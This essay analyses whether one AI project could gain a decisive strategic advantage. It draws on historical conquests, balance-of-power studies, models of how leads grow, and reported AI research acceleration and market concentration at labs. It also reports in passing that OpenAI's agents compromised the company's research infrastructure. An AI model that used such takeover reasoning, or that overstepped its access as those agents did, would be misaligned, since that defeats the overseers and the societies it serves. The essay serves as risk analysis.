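Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) treats both conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. It also covers Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought that a would-be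 ruler needs more power than the rest of the world combined, whereas the conquistadors started with far less power than their opponents.

The Spaniards brought steel weapons, guns, horses and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs could not have copied in two years. But they also had help from local allies, who made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army, according to Kokotajlo. Many hated Aztec rule and wrongly expected to keep a privileged position after the war. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor and much of the population. Pizarro reached the Inca empire just as a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother was ending.

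Europeans achieved much less where they had no such help from disease. In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that early modern Europe did not use its new tactics and armies in its overseas expeditions. He attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution mainly to Europeans' local allies and their deference to strong local powers. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of Sharman's book on the subject, adds that between 1500 and 1800 Europeans created notable land empires only in the Americas and mostly held small coastal footholds in Africa and Asia.

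Kokotajlo points out that Afonso's campaigns succeeded without an epidemic, but they won ports rather than empires. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disease, because many Asian states had guns and so faced a smaller technological gap. Kokotajlo also chose famous successes, whereas only four of the roughly 300 men Pánfilo de Narváez led into Florida in 1528 survived. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian, but said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that further reading had not changed his overall opinion.

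The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas are good evidence that a small group can take over a much larger society by exploiting its divisions. An AI might do the same, and adding up the strength of its opponents would then overstate their ability to resist. But Spain had no comparable lead over Portugal, France or England, which had similar ships and guns and soon built their own empires in the Americas.

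### Britain's industrial lead

Britain began to industrialise in the eighteenth century, decades before its neighbours. Parliament tried to protect the lead by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export many kinds of machine. The bans failed. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorised the design of its spinning machines and left for the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had a mill running in Rhode Island. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

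Britain's industrial lead lasted most of a century. It helped Britain force open China's ports and build an empire that eventually held nearly a quarter of the world's people. But it never gave Britain control of the other great powers, and they caught up. By 1913 Germany was making more than twice as much steel as Britain, and the United States about four times as much.

Britain lost its industrial lead because a great many people in an industrial economy know how it works and can sell that knowledge. A single company can protect its secrets more easily, so Kokotajlo doesn't regard Britain's failure to keep its lead as a strong argument against a lasting lead in AI.

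### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union took four more years, until August 1949, to test its own, even though it had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb.

Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The mathematician John von Neumann advocated a preventive nuclear war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported one. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch plan, which would have placed nuclear weapons under an international agency and removed the veto that permanent members of the United Nations Security Council held over nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the Soviet Union could easily be outvoted, and the plan collapsed.

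Bostrom asks why the United States didn't go further, and why a superintelligence might. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarises his reasons. The first is that people are averse to risk, while an AI need not be. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will rarely risk all its territory to gain a tenth more.

How much this matters depends on what the leader already has. Suppose it would lose everything if its attempt failed. A state that holds half of the world's resources, roughly the American share of industrial output in 1945, can at most double its holdings. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should attack only when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If it is more cautious and values them in proportion to the square root of their amount, the threshold is 71 per cent. For a project that holds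 1 per cent of the world's resources, the thresholds are 1 and 10 per cent. Even a cautious AI that began with very little would therefore have more reason to gamble than a bold superpower. An AI whose goals needed few resources would have less reason to gamble.

Bostrom's second reason is internal division. If a faction with 60 per cent of the power suppresses the other 40 per cent, its members have to worry that some of them will be suppressed next. A single AI with one set of goals does not face this problem, though the copies in Anthropic's experiment did fight one another.

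The last reason concerns the harm an attack would do. Bombing some twenty Soviet cities would have killed an enormous number of people, and the American public might not have supported it. A superintelligence might find a way to disarm every opponent without killing anyone. This is a convincing reason to expect less restraint, but it depends on the weapon rather than the nature of the AI, since a government that could disarm its enemies without bloodshed would be tempted too.

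It is also doubtful that the United States had a usable advantage. It had only about ten atomic bombs in 1946, and bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet air defences. The Soviet Union had kept fighting after Germany overran much of its most valuable territory in 1941 and 1942, and its army could have struck back at Western Europe. The American arsenal grew to about 200 bombs by 1949, but by then the monopoly was ending. The United States had invented the bomb years ahead of the Soviet Union, but it spent most of those years building enough bombs to matter.

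If an attack would probably have failed, the American decision not to launch one suggests that a state can have a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence and still lack a decisive strategic advantage. The decision is poor evidence that states hold back from world domination when they could achieve it.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a lead of months

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo asked whether one project could gain such an advantage even if AI progress were gradual and widely shared. For the sake of argument, he accepted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still put the probability that a single project could take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

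He began by suggesting that, several times in the past three centuries, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it had been thirty years earlier. To quantify this, he used the Elo ratings of chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 91 per cent of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 was 400 points above the whole world of 1910. In 1941, by contrast, the Axis powers were perhaps 300 points below everyone else combined, which implies a 15 per cent chance of winning.

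Kokotajlo also cited iron-hulled steamships, which made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, before later ships did the same to them. In a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, he argued, the newer ones would shoot down the older ones until their ammunition ran out. He added that small, advanced nations had repeatedly defeated large empires, and that in 1910 any one of the great powers could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted.

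If thirty years were enough then, a proportionally shorter lead should be enough when everything moves faster.

| Speed of progress compared with the Industrial Revolution | Lead equivalent to 30 years | What a six-month lead is equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 5 years |
| 60 times | 6 months | 30 years |
| 100 times | 0.3 years, or under 4 months | 50 years |

Kokotajlo's range of 0.3 to 3 years therefore depends on the speed of progress. A lead of 0.3 years would be enough at the highest speed, but at the lowest speed it would equal only three years of industrial progress.

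Kokotajlo then had to explain how a project could get so far ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. In his model, each project can use all public discoveries plus its own hidden ones. The project with the most hidden discoveries can use more than anyone else, so it works faster and its lead grows. Spies and leaks would reduce the lead, but Kokotajlo doubted that they would speed up 10 to 100 times, since the people and institutions would be much the same as today. Investors had also let AI companies go years without a profit, so a leader could afford to hide its results instead of selling them.

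In the scenario Kokotajlo thought plausible, the leading companies stop publishing, and one company's lead shrinks from a year to six months by the middle of the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, which would require progress to be 30 to 300 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he started with, 10 to 100 times as fast, six months would equal 5 to 50 years.

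Kokotajlo's match-ups between eras assume opponents thirty years behind. He argued separately that such a gap could arise between AI projects, so the assumption is not circular. But it makes the historical examples weaker than they seem, because rivals at the frontier were never thirty years apart. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched one the next year. Britain's *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906 and made every older battleship obsolete, but Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909.

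A thirty-year lead might not have been enough for conquest. The German army of 1939, sent back to 1910, would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts, because no one then made them in the necessary quantity or quality. Kokotajlo thought the army could have conquered Western Europe first and reorganised industry there. A conqueror may also fail to keep control. The United States was decades ahead of the Taliban in military technology and drove them from Kabul within weeks in 2001, but the Taliban retook the city in 2021.

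### The flaw Kokotajlo found

A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo realised that he had confused two ways to measure a lead. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he explained that a project's lead in hidden ideas can grow while its lead in time shrinks. ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage.)

His illustration is a pair of identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project hides all its ideas. If most ideas are public, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. If the wind provides 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration, that car still gains a little distance, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

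Suppose, for example, that ordinary progress brings 10 new ideas a year, so a three-year lead is 30 ideas. Progress then speeds up tenfold, to 100 ideas a year. The leader finds 10 of these itself and hides them, and everyone shares the other 90. If the runner-up hides nothing of its own, after three years the leader is 60 ideas ahead, double its original lead. But the runner-up now gains 90 ideas a year, so it is only eight months behind. The argument works only if the leader stays three years ahead.

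After correcting a mistake in his argument that none of his readers had caught, Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He wrote that his core argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely a takeoff is distributed, the more strongly this effect works against any single winner.

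Kokotajlo left open the possibility of a single winner. When a reader asked whether the power to take over should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he answered that it might. In the example above, a lead of thirty years in ordinary times is 300 ideas. If a lead of 300 ideas is enough at any speed, a leader that hides 10 per cent of all new ideas will have it once the world has made 270 years' worth of ordinary progress. A leader that hides 30 per cent will need 90 years' worth, which would take nine years at ten times the ordinary speed and eleven months at a hundred times. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the share of new research that the leader hides. Kokotajlo thought that a company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to take over.

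Kokotajlo still believed that thirty years had been enough of a lead in the industrial era, and he admitted to being confused by a conflict between his model and history, in which rapid takeovers have happened many times. He also thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely with AI than in earlier periods, since spying might not speed up as much as research. Christiano agreed that a major nation could pull ahead in this way but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that the company he had in mind would gain control of the American government, rather than fight it, through lobbying and activism that AI made more effective. By then he was more interested in points of no return, after which people could no longer prevent a bad outcome, than in whether any single party could conquer the world.

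### How often coalitions have stopped a dominant power

The great powers of the industrial era kept one another in check, and many scholars of international relations have regarded this as normal. According to balance-of-power theory, a state that threatens to dominate the others provokes them to arm and form alliances, so lasting domination is rare. If that were reliably true, it would be a strong reason to doubt that the first superintelligence could rule alone.

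Most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory came from modern Europe. In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and William Wohlforth assembled eight case studies from elsewhere, including Assyria, ancient India and China, the rise of Rome, and the Americas before and after Columbus. They report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Wohlforth, Little and colleagues brought the dispute to a leading journal with *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007). According to one reader's summary, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), the book concludes overall that balancing occurred about half of the time.

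Kaufman and colleagues discuss several reasons why resistance fails. Coalitions face familiar problems such as free-riding and bribes from the strongest state. Threatened states may also be unsure which neighbour is the real danger, and weakening one would-be ruler may help another. Even states that know what to copy can be slow to do it, because reforms that would strengthen the state harm powerful people at home.

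The book also raises the possibility that Europe was different because powers from its edge, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly entered the contest and restored the balance. A superintelligence trying to take over the whole world would face no such newcomers, unless secret or later AI projects could play the same part.

These findings don't establish that one power usually conquers everyone. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as dominated if one state controls most of it. Their classic example is Rome, which never subdued the Parthian Empire or many of the German tribes. By definition, a singleton would have no rival like Parthia outside its control. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni contested the 2007 test in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (2009), and Wohlforth and several co-authors published a reply.

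Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of alliances and found that European states often united against the strongest land power but much less often against the leading sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and states were more likely to ally with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. This fits Britain's experience and suggests that a leading AI might meet little organised resistance as long as it traded and left governments in place.

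*Balancing in Neorealism* (Parent and Rosato, 2015) found that over the past two centuries great powers usually avoided alliances against their rivals but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. If AI projects behaved similarly, how quickly they could copy the leader would matter more than how strong a coalition they could form against it.

Nexon's *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory and concluded that a balance is not the normal condition of international relations. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), he wrote that the evidence contradicts strong versions of the theory but might be consistent with a weak one, in which states tend to resist a dominant power but don't necessarily succeed. At most, we can probably assume the same of rival AIs.

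### Copied minds and shorter delays

No past technological leader could copy its best people. Cortés had a few hundred Spaniards and could not make more, and the Manhattan Project depended on a limited supply of physicists. A project whose AI matched its best researcher could run as many copies as its computers allowed. The copies could also work as administrators. Kaufman and colleagues note that empires grew larger and more stable when their rulers found better ways to administer and communicate with distant territory. A large supply of capable, loyal administrators would remove one of the oldest limits on conquest.

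But rivals can steal an AI model by copying it, and they would not have to rebuild what they stole. Samuel Slater had to rebuild the textile machines from memory, and Soviet scientists with American bomb designs still had to produce their own plutonium.

Past rivals also had much more time. Germany and the United States spent decades catching up with Britain, and the Soviet Union needed four years to match the American bomb. In a takeoff lasting months, governments might not agree on a budget before it ended. Kokotajlo assumed that the lead needed for conquest would shrink in proportion to the speed of progress, but this holds only if factories and armies speed up as much as research does. If research ran a hundred times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution and construction only ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of weapons research at the Industrial Revolution's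 pace, but only five years of building the weapons. The leader's rivals would be just as slow to build their defences.

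## How large today's leads are and whether they widen

A leader can pull further ahead in capability while its lead in time stays the same, as Kokotajlo's two cars illustrate. A simple growth law shows when this happens.

### The condition for a lead to widen

Suppose that a project's capability, C, grows in proportion to its own power k:

dC/dt = a × Cᵏ

Here a is a constant, and k measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. Dividing by C gives the proportional growth rate, a × Cᵏ⁻¹. If k is above 1, this rate rises with capability, so the leader grows faster than the follower and the ratio of their capabilities widens. If k is 1, both grow at the same rate and the ratio stays fixed. If k is below 1, the follower grows faster and the ratio shrinks towards 1.

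The value of k also determines how long each doubling takes compared with the one before. In the table, the leader is three months ahead and its latest doubling took three months, so it starts with twice the follower's capability.

| k | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Ratio after the leader grows 8-fold | Ratio after it grows 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 1.2 | 1.02 |
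| 1 | The same | 2 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 2.8 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 4.7 | 203 |

At k = 1.5, capability would become infinite in a little over seven months, so the law must stop holding before then. Of Bostrom's two illustrations of an intelligence explosion, one corresponds to k = 1 and the other to k close to 2 well after the crossover.

The follower stays exactly three months behind in every row, so a steady gap in months is compatible with a capability lead that is shrinking, constant or growing. To tell which, researchers also need to know whether doubling times are getting shorter. The scale they use for capability matters less. If they used the square of C instead of C, a k of 1.4 would become 1.2, but any k above 1 would stay above 1.

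The law assumes that both projects follow the same path and that each relies on its own AI. If the follower could rent the leader's best system to do its research, both might gain the same amount of capability each month, and the ratio would shrink towards 1 for any k above zero.

Millidge adds the condition that, during self-improvement, capability must double in a much shorter time than the lead. At k = 1, a three-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every three months, but about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week, so a lead can be overwhelming even if it never widens.

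Millidge doubts that doublings will be so short. Training a new model often takes three to six months, so a leader three months ahead might complete only one cycle of improvement, or none, before its rival begins the same cycle. Changes to the software around a model and learning on the job without retraining would both be faster. Millidge also leans towards k below 1, partly because each equal reduction in a model's errors has required doubling the resources used to train it.

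### Gaps between developers

The publicly visible gaps between the leading AI companies are small. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in late October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, which put Google closer to the top than it had been since February. In June, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the three companies had stayed within a few months of each other for about two years.

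Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long they take to match the scores of the best closed models. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters most for an attack on a rival's computers. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

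Another measure of the gap is the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind on this measure. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla estimates that the open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

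Such extrapolations have a poor record. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one headline index and projected that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found Kimi 93 days behind. Dborin didn't trust the projection. Across 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

The choice of tests can hide a gap between models or make one appear. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against comparing all models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is designed for the models of its time. Once the leader and the follower both get nearly everything right, similar scores show little about which is better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter to self-improvement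 are becoming harder to measure.

Public scores also depend on when companies release their models. Suppose a closed developer holds a finished model back for four months, while an open-weight developer releases its own after one month. If the open-weight model comes out three months after the closed one, it was finished six months later. A company that keeps its best model for internal use could have an even larger lead, which public scores would not show.

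Counting unreleased models also changes the measured pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as following the old trend, except for one jump at Claude Mythos. That reading no longer fits when the internal models are included.

### How far AI speeds up AI research

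The leading companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to building its successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

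If that 26 per cent of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the total speed-up could be much larger.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, and in the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

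OpenAI's sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run trained models. OpenAI had warned in September that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

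METR has produced the most direct estimate of the overall effect. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about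 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. If the difference is real, Anthropic might be pulling away from its competitors. METR says the difference could instead arise because earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. The tie at the top of the public index in October doesn't suggest that Anthropic was pulling away, though a comparison of unreleased models might.

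In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Research labour and computing power

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on computing power and on software improvements that make better use of it. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must triple to double the total. If software used to supply two-thirds, its progress must be two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range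 of two to three for the software speed-up to allow for more uncertainty.

Software progress needs both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes they matter about equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of each. Speeding up software progress two to three times therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. The faster pace also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks it would currently take perhaps ten times as much. Anthropic's staff have informally reported gains of about twelve times.

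These estimates imply steeply diminishing returns to research labour. About ten times as much labour has only doubled the pace of progress. On the same assumptions, doubling it again would take about five times as much labour again, even if new ideas became no harder to find. The feedback can keep strengthening only if better models supply extra labour faster than the work gets harder.

Under the square-root formula, additional labour can also make up for scarce computing power indefinitely. But if testing an idea always takes an experiment of a certain size, the number of experiments will eventually limit the pace. OpenAI already calls computing power a "gating factor" and expects it to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) stresses that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't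 check this in detail because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.

A shortage of computing power would slow the leader, but it could also preserve its lead, because a follower can learn an idea in an afternoon but needs much longer to build new data centres. But a follower that already had more chips could overtake a leader that had better ideas.

### Which values of k fit the evidence

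The growth law turns a measured acceleration into a rough value of k. If capability doubles n times while the pace of growth rises by a factor s, then

k = 1 + log₂(s) / n

Suppose that capability used to double every six months. At 1.9 times that pace, it doubles 3.8 times a year, and k is about 1.24. Using the estimate for all developers, 1.4, k is 1.17. Across METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9, k lies between 1.06 and 1.26. Counting only the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI lowers the central figure from 1.24 to 1.21. If capability used to double only once a year, the central figure would be about 1.5. All these values are above 1, which implies that a lead between projects on the same path would widen.

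But this calculation assumes that the acceleration came from capability feeding back into research and will continue as capability rises. The previous acceleration did not work that way. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. This change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

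The same formula would also have put k well above 1 then, although the likely cause was a new method that every developer could adopt. METR also fitted one faster pace to the whole year since October 2025, so its result could reflect a single step upwards. A second year of increasing speed without unusually fast growth in computing power would be much better evidence that k is above 1.

A k of 1 or less is also possible. If progress sped up and has since continued at a steady pace, k is 1, but only if the developers' own AI drove all of that growth. Computing power has also been increasing, and OpenAI reports that its supply has grown significantly since 2025. If progress would have slowed without such increases, the feedback from AI alone corresponds to a k below 1.

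The evidence is therefore consistent with a k from somewhat below 1 to about 1.3, on a scale where capability used to double every six months. It is also consistent with leads of zero to a few months among the top companies' public models, and about three to seven months for closed models over open-weight ones, though hidden leads could be longer.

How much a lead will be worth depends heavily on where the true values fall in these ranges. At 1.9 times the old pace, capability doubles about every 3.2 months, so a three-month lead is worth a factor of nearly 2 in capability. If k is 1, it will still be worth that much in several years. If k is 1.24, the doubling time falls to two weeks in about a year and a half, and a three-month lead is then worth a factor of about 20. If the true acceleration is only 1.1 and k is 1.06, the doubling time takes about ten years to fall to two weeks.

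Cotra notes that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year, which is possible if the feedback is stronger than these averages suggest. In the June essay, Cotra had argued that if one company is a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers, it might soon have systems vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

### What spreads a lead and what protects it

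All these figures leave out imitation. Measure the gap between the leader and the follower in doublings, and suppose that leaks close a fixed share of it every month. If D is the doubling time in months and the gap is small, the lead widens only when

0.69 × (k − 1) / D

is greater than that share. With k at 1.24 and doublings of 3.2 months, this comes to 0.05, so leaks that close more than 5 per cent of the gap each month are enough to make the lead shrink. With doublings of two weeks, they would have to close a third of it every month. Moderate leakage could thus hold the leading companies together today and still fail to do so in a fast takeoff, unless ideas also spread faster.

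Leaks differ in what they give the follower. A published method or a researcher who changes employers brings an idea that the follower still has to implement and test. A follower that steals a model gets the finished product. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can transfer many of the stronger model's skills without revealing how its developer produced them, but only if the follower can query that model.

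Open-weight releases limit how far behind any competent project can fall. As long as developers keep publishing strong models, a newcomer with enough computing power can start from one that is perhaps three to seven months behind the closed frontier. However, Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Others can use and modify these models, but can't easily reproduce them or learn how to build the next generation. Governments could also stop such releases. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 but declined to impose one.

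The leading companies try to keep their methods secret. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It must therefore think that competitors lack something useful. The deleted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help outsiders judge how large the company's hidden lead is. Protecting a lead in this way also makes it harder to know whether the lead is becoming dangerous.

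Protection can also slow the leader down. In July OpenAI found that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In August it added further restrictions after seeing signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, computing power for experiments on Astra-class models had fallen by another 59 per cent. Researchers moved most of it to other models, so the total hardly changed, but work on the most advanced system slowed. Strict measures against theft could cause similar delays, which would partly cancel the lead they protected.

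If k is above 1, a leader needs to keep its model entirely private so that competitors cannot distill it or use it in their own research. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally. Competitors could then do their research with the leader's best AI, and a small lead would tend to shrink even if self-improvement kept accelerating. Someone would have to verify that companies were not holding back better models, and competitors would still need enough computing power to use the models they bought access to.

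## Economic monopoly without conquest

A leader might also dominate the world without attacking anyone. It could sell services nobody else could match, invest the profits, and keep growing until every other economy was much smaller than its own. Each step could be ordinary trade, so its rivals would have no act of aggression to resist. If the leader were a company, it would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI.

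### What favours a single supplier

A developer trains a model once, however many customers the model later serves, and each extra answer costs little to produce. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) identifies this as a classic case of economies of scale. The largest seller can spread its training costs over the most customers. The same model can edit text, check code and give health advice, so those customers can come from many industries.

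High fixed costs also limit how many developers can survive. Suppose customers pay $100 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $20 billion a year on training to stay competitive. That surplus can support five developers. If training costs triple every year while the surplus doubles, it can support three developers after one year, two after two years and one after three. If the surplus also triples, all five can survive. Korinek and Vipra thought it was unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

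The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and few newcomers could sign contracts on that scale.

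User data is a weaker source of monopoly. Conversations with customers can help train the next model, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider them the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a company with less data can gain ground if each extra batch of data adds less than the one before.

The feedback from AI that improves AI could matter much more, and Korinek and Vipra warn that it could eventually create a large monopoly.

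### What keeps rivals in the market

So far, an early lead in sales has not lasted. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic was ahead. Ehsan (2026) reports its revenue at an annual rate of $81 billion in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion. OpenAI thus lost first place within three years, but its 2023 models did little AI research, so its case is weak evidence about a leader whose AI does most of that research.

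Korinek and Vipra compared the AI market in 2024 to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of one more unit. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in under twenty months. Such prices leave little to pay for training, so a price war can end in monopoly once the weaker sellers give up. In many digital platform markets, companies lost money for years before the one or few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

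Anthropic doesn't yet earn profits of that kind. It made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Heavy investment can hold down a future monopolist's profits, so these figures don't show where the market is heading.

Customers can help keep several developers in business by buying from more than one. Unlike a social network, a chatbot becomes little more useful to a person when other people use it, and a company can design its software to work with several models. But habit and flat subscription fees discourage switching.

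Developers also depend on other companies for computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025. To use more than half, it would have needed six to nine times as much while everyone else's use stayed the same. Its suppliers would have had to agree, and some of them build competing models.

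Competition authorities can intervene too. Korinek and Vipra suggest that they block mergers with potential competitors, require developers to treat all customers alike, and ensure that outsiders quickly get access to the leaders' most intelligent tools. That access would directly weaken the feedback from AI to AI research.

### How productive one laboratory would have to be

According to a calculation in a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, a project with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. If the project would ordinarily produce $1 billion of goods and services a year, it would then produce $10 trillion. Everyone else produced roughly $80 trillion, so the project's share of the total would have been about 11 per cent. Christiano remarked that this was still a modest fraction, and that a 1,000-fold gain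 would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries.

Today's laboratories start from much larger budgets. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and loss imply costs of $17.5 billion, or about $70 billion a year. The table uses a round $100 trillion for the rest of the world's output and $2.7 trillion for military spending, about its 2024 level.

| What the laboratory would produce | Gain needed with a $1 billion budget | Gain needed with a $70 billion budget |
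|---|---|---|
| As much as the world spends on its militaries | 2,700-fold | 39-fold |
| A tenth of world output | 11,000-fold | 160-fold |
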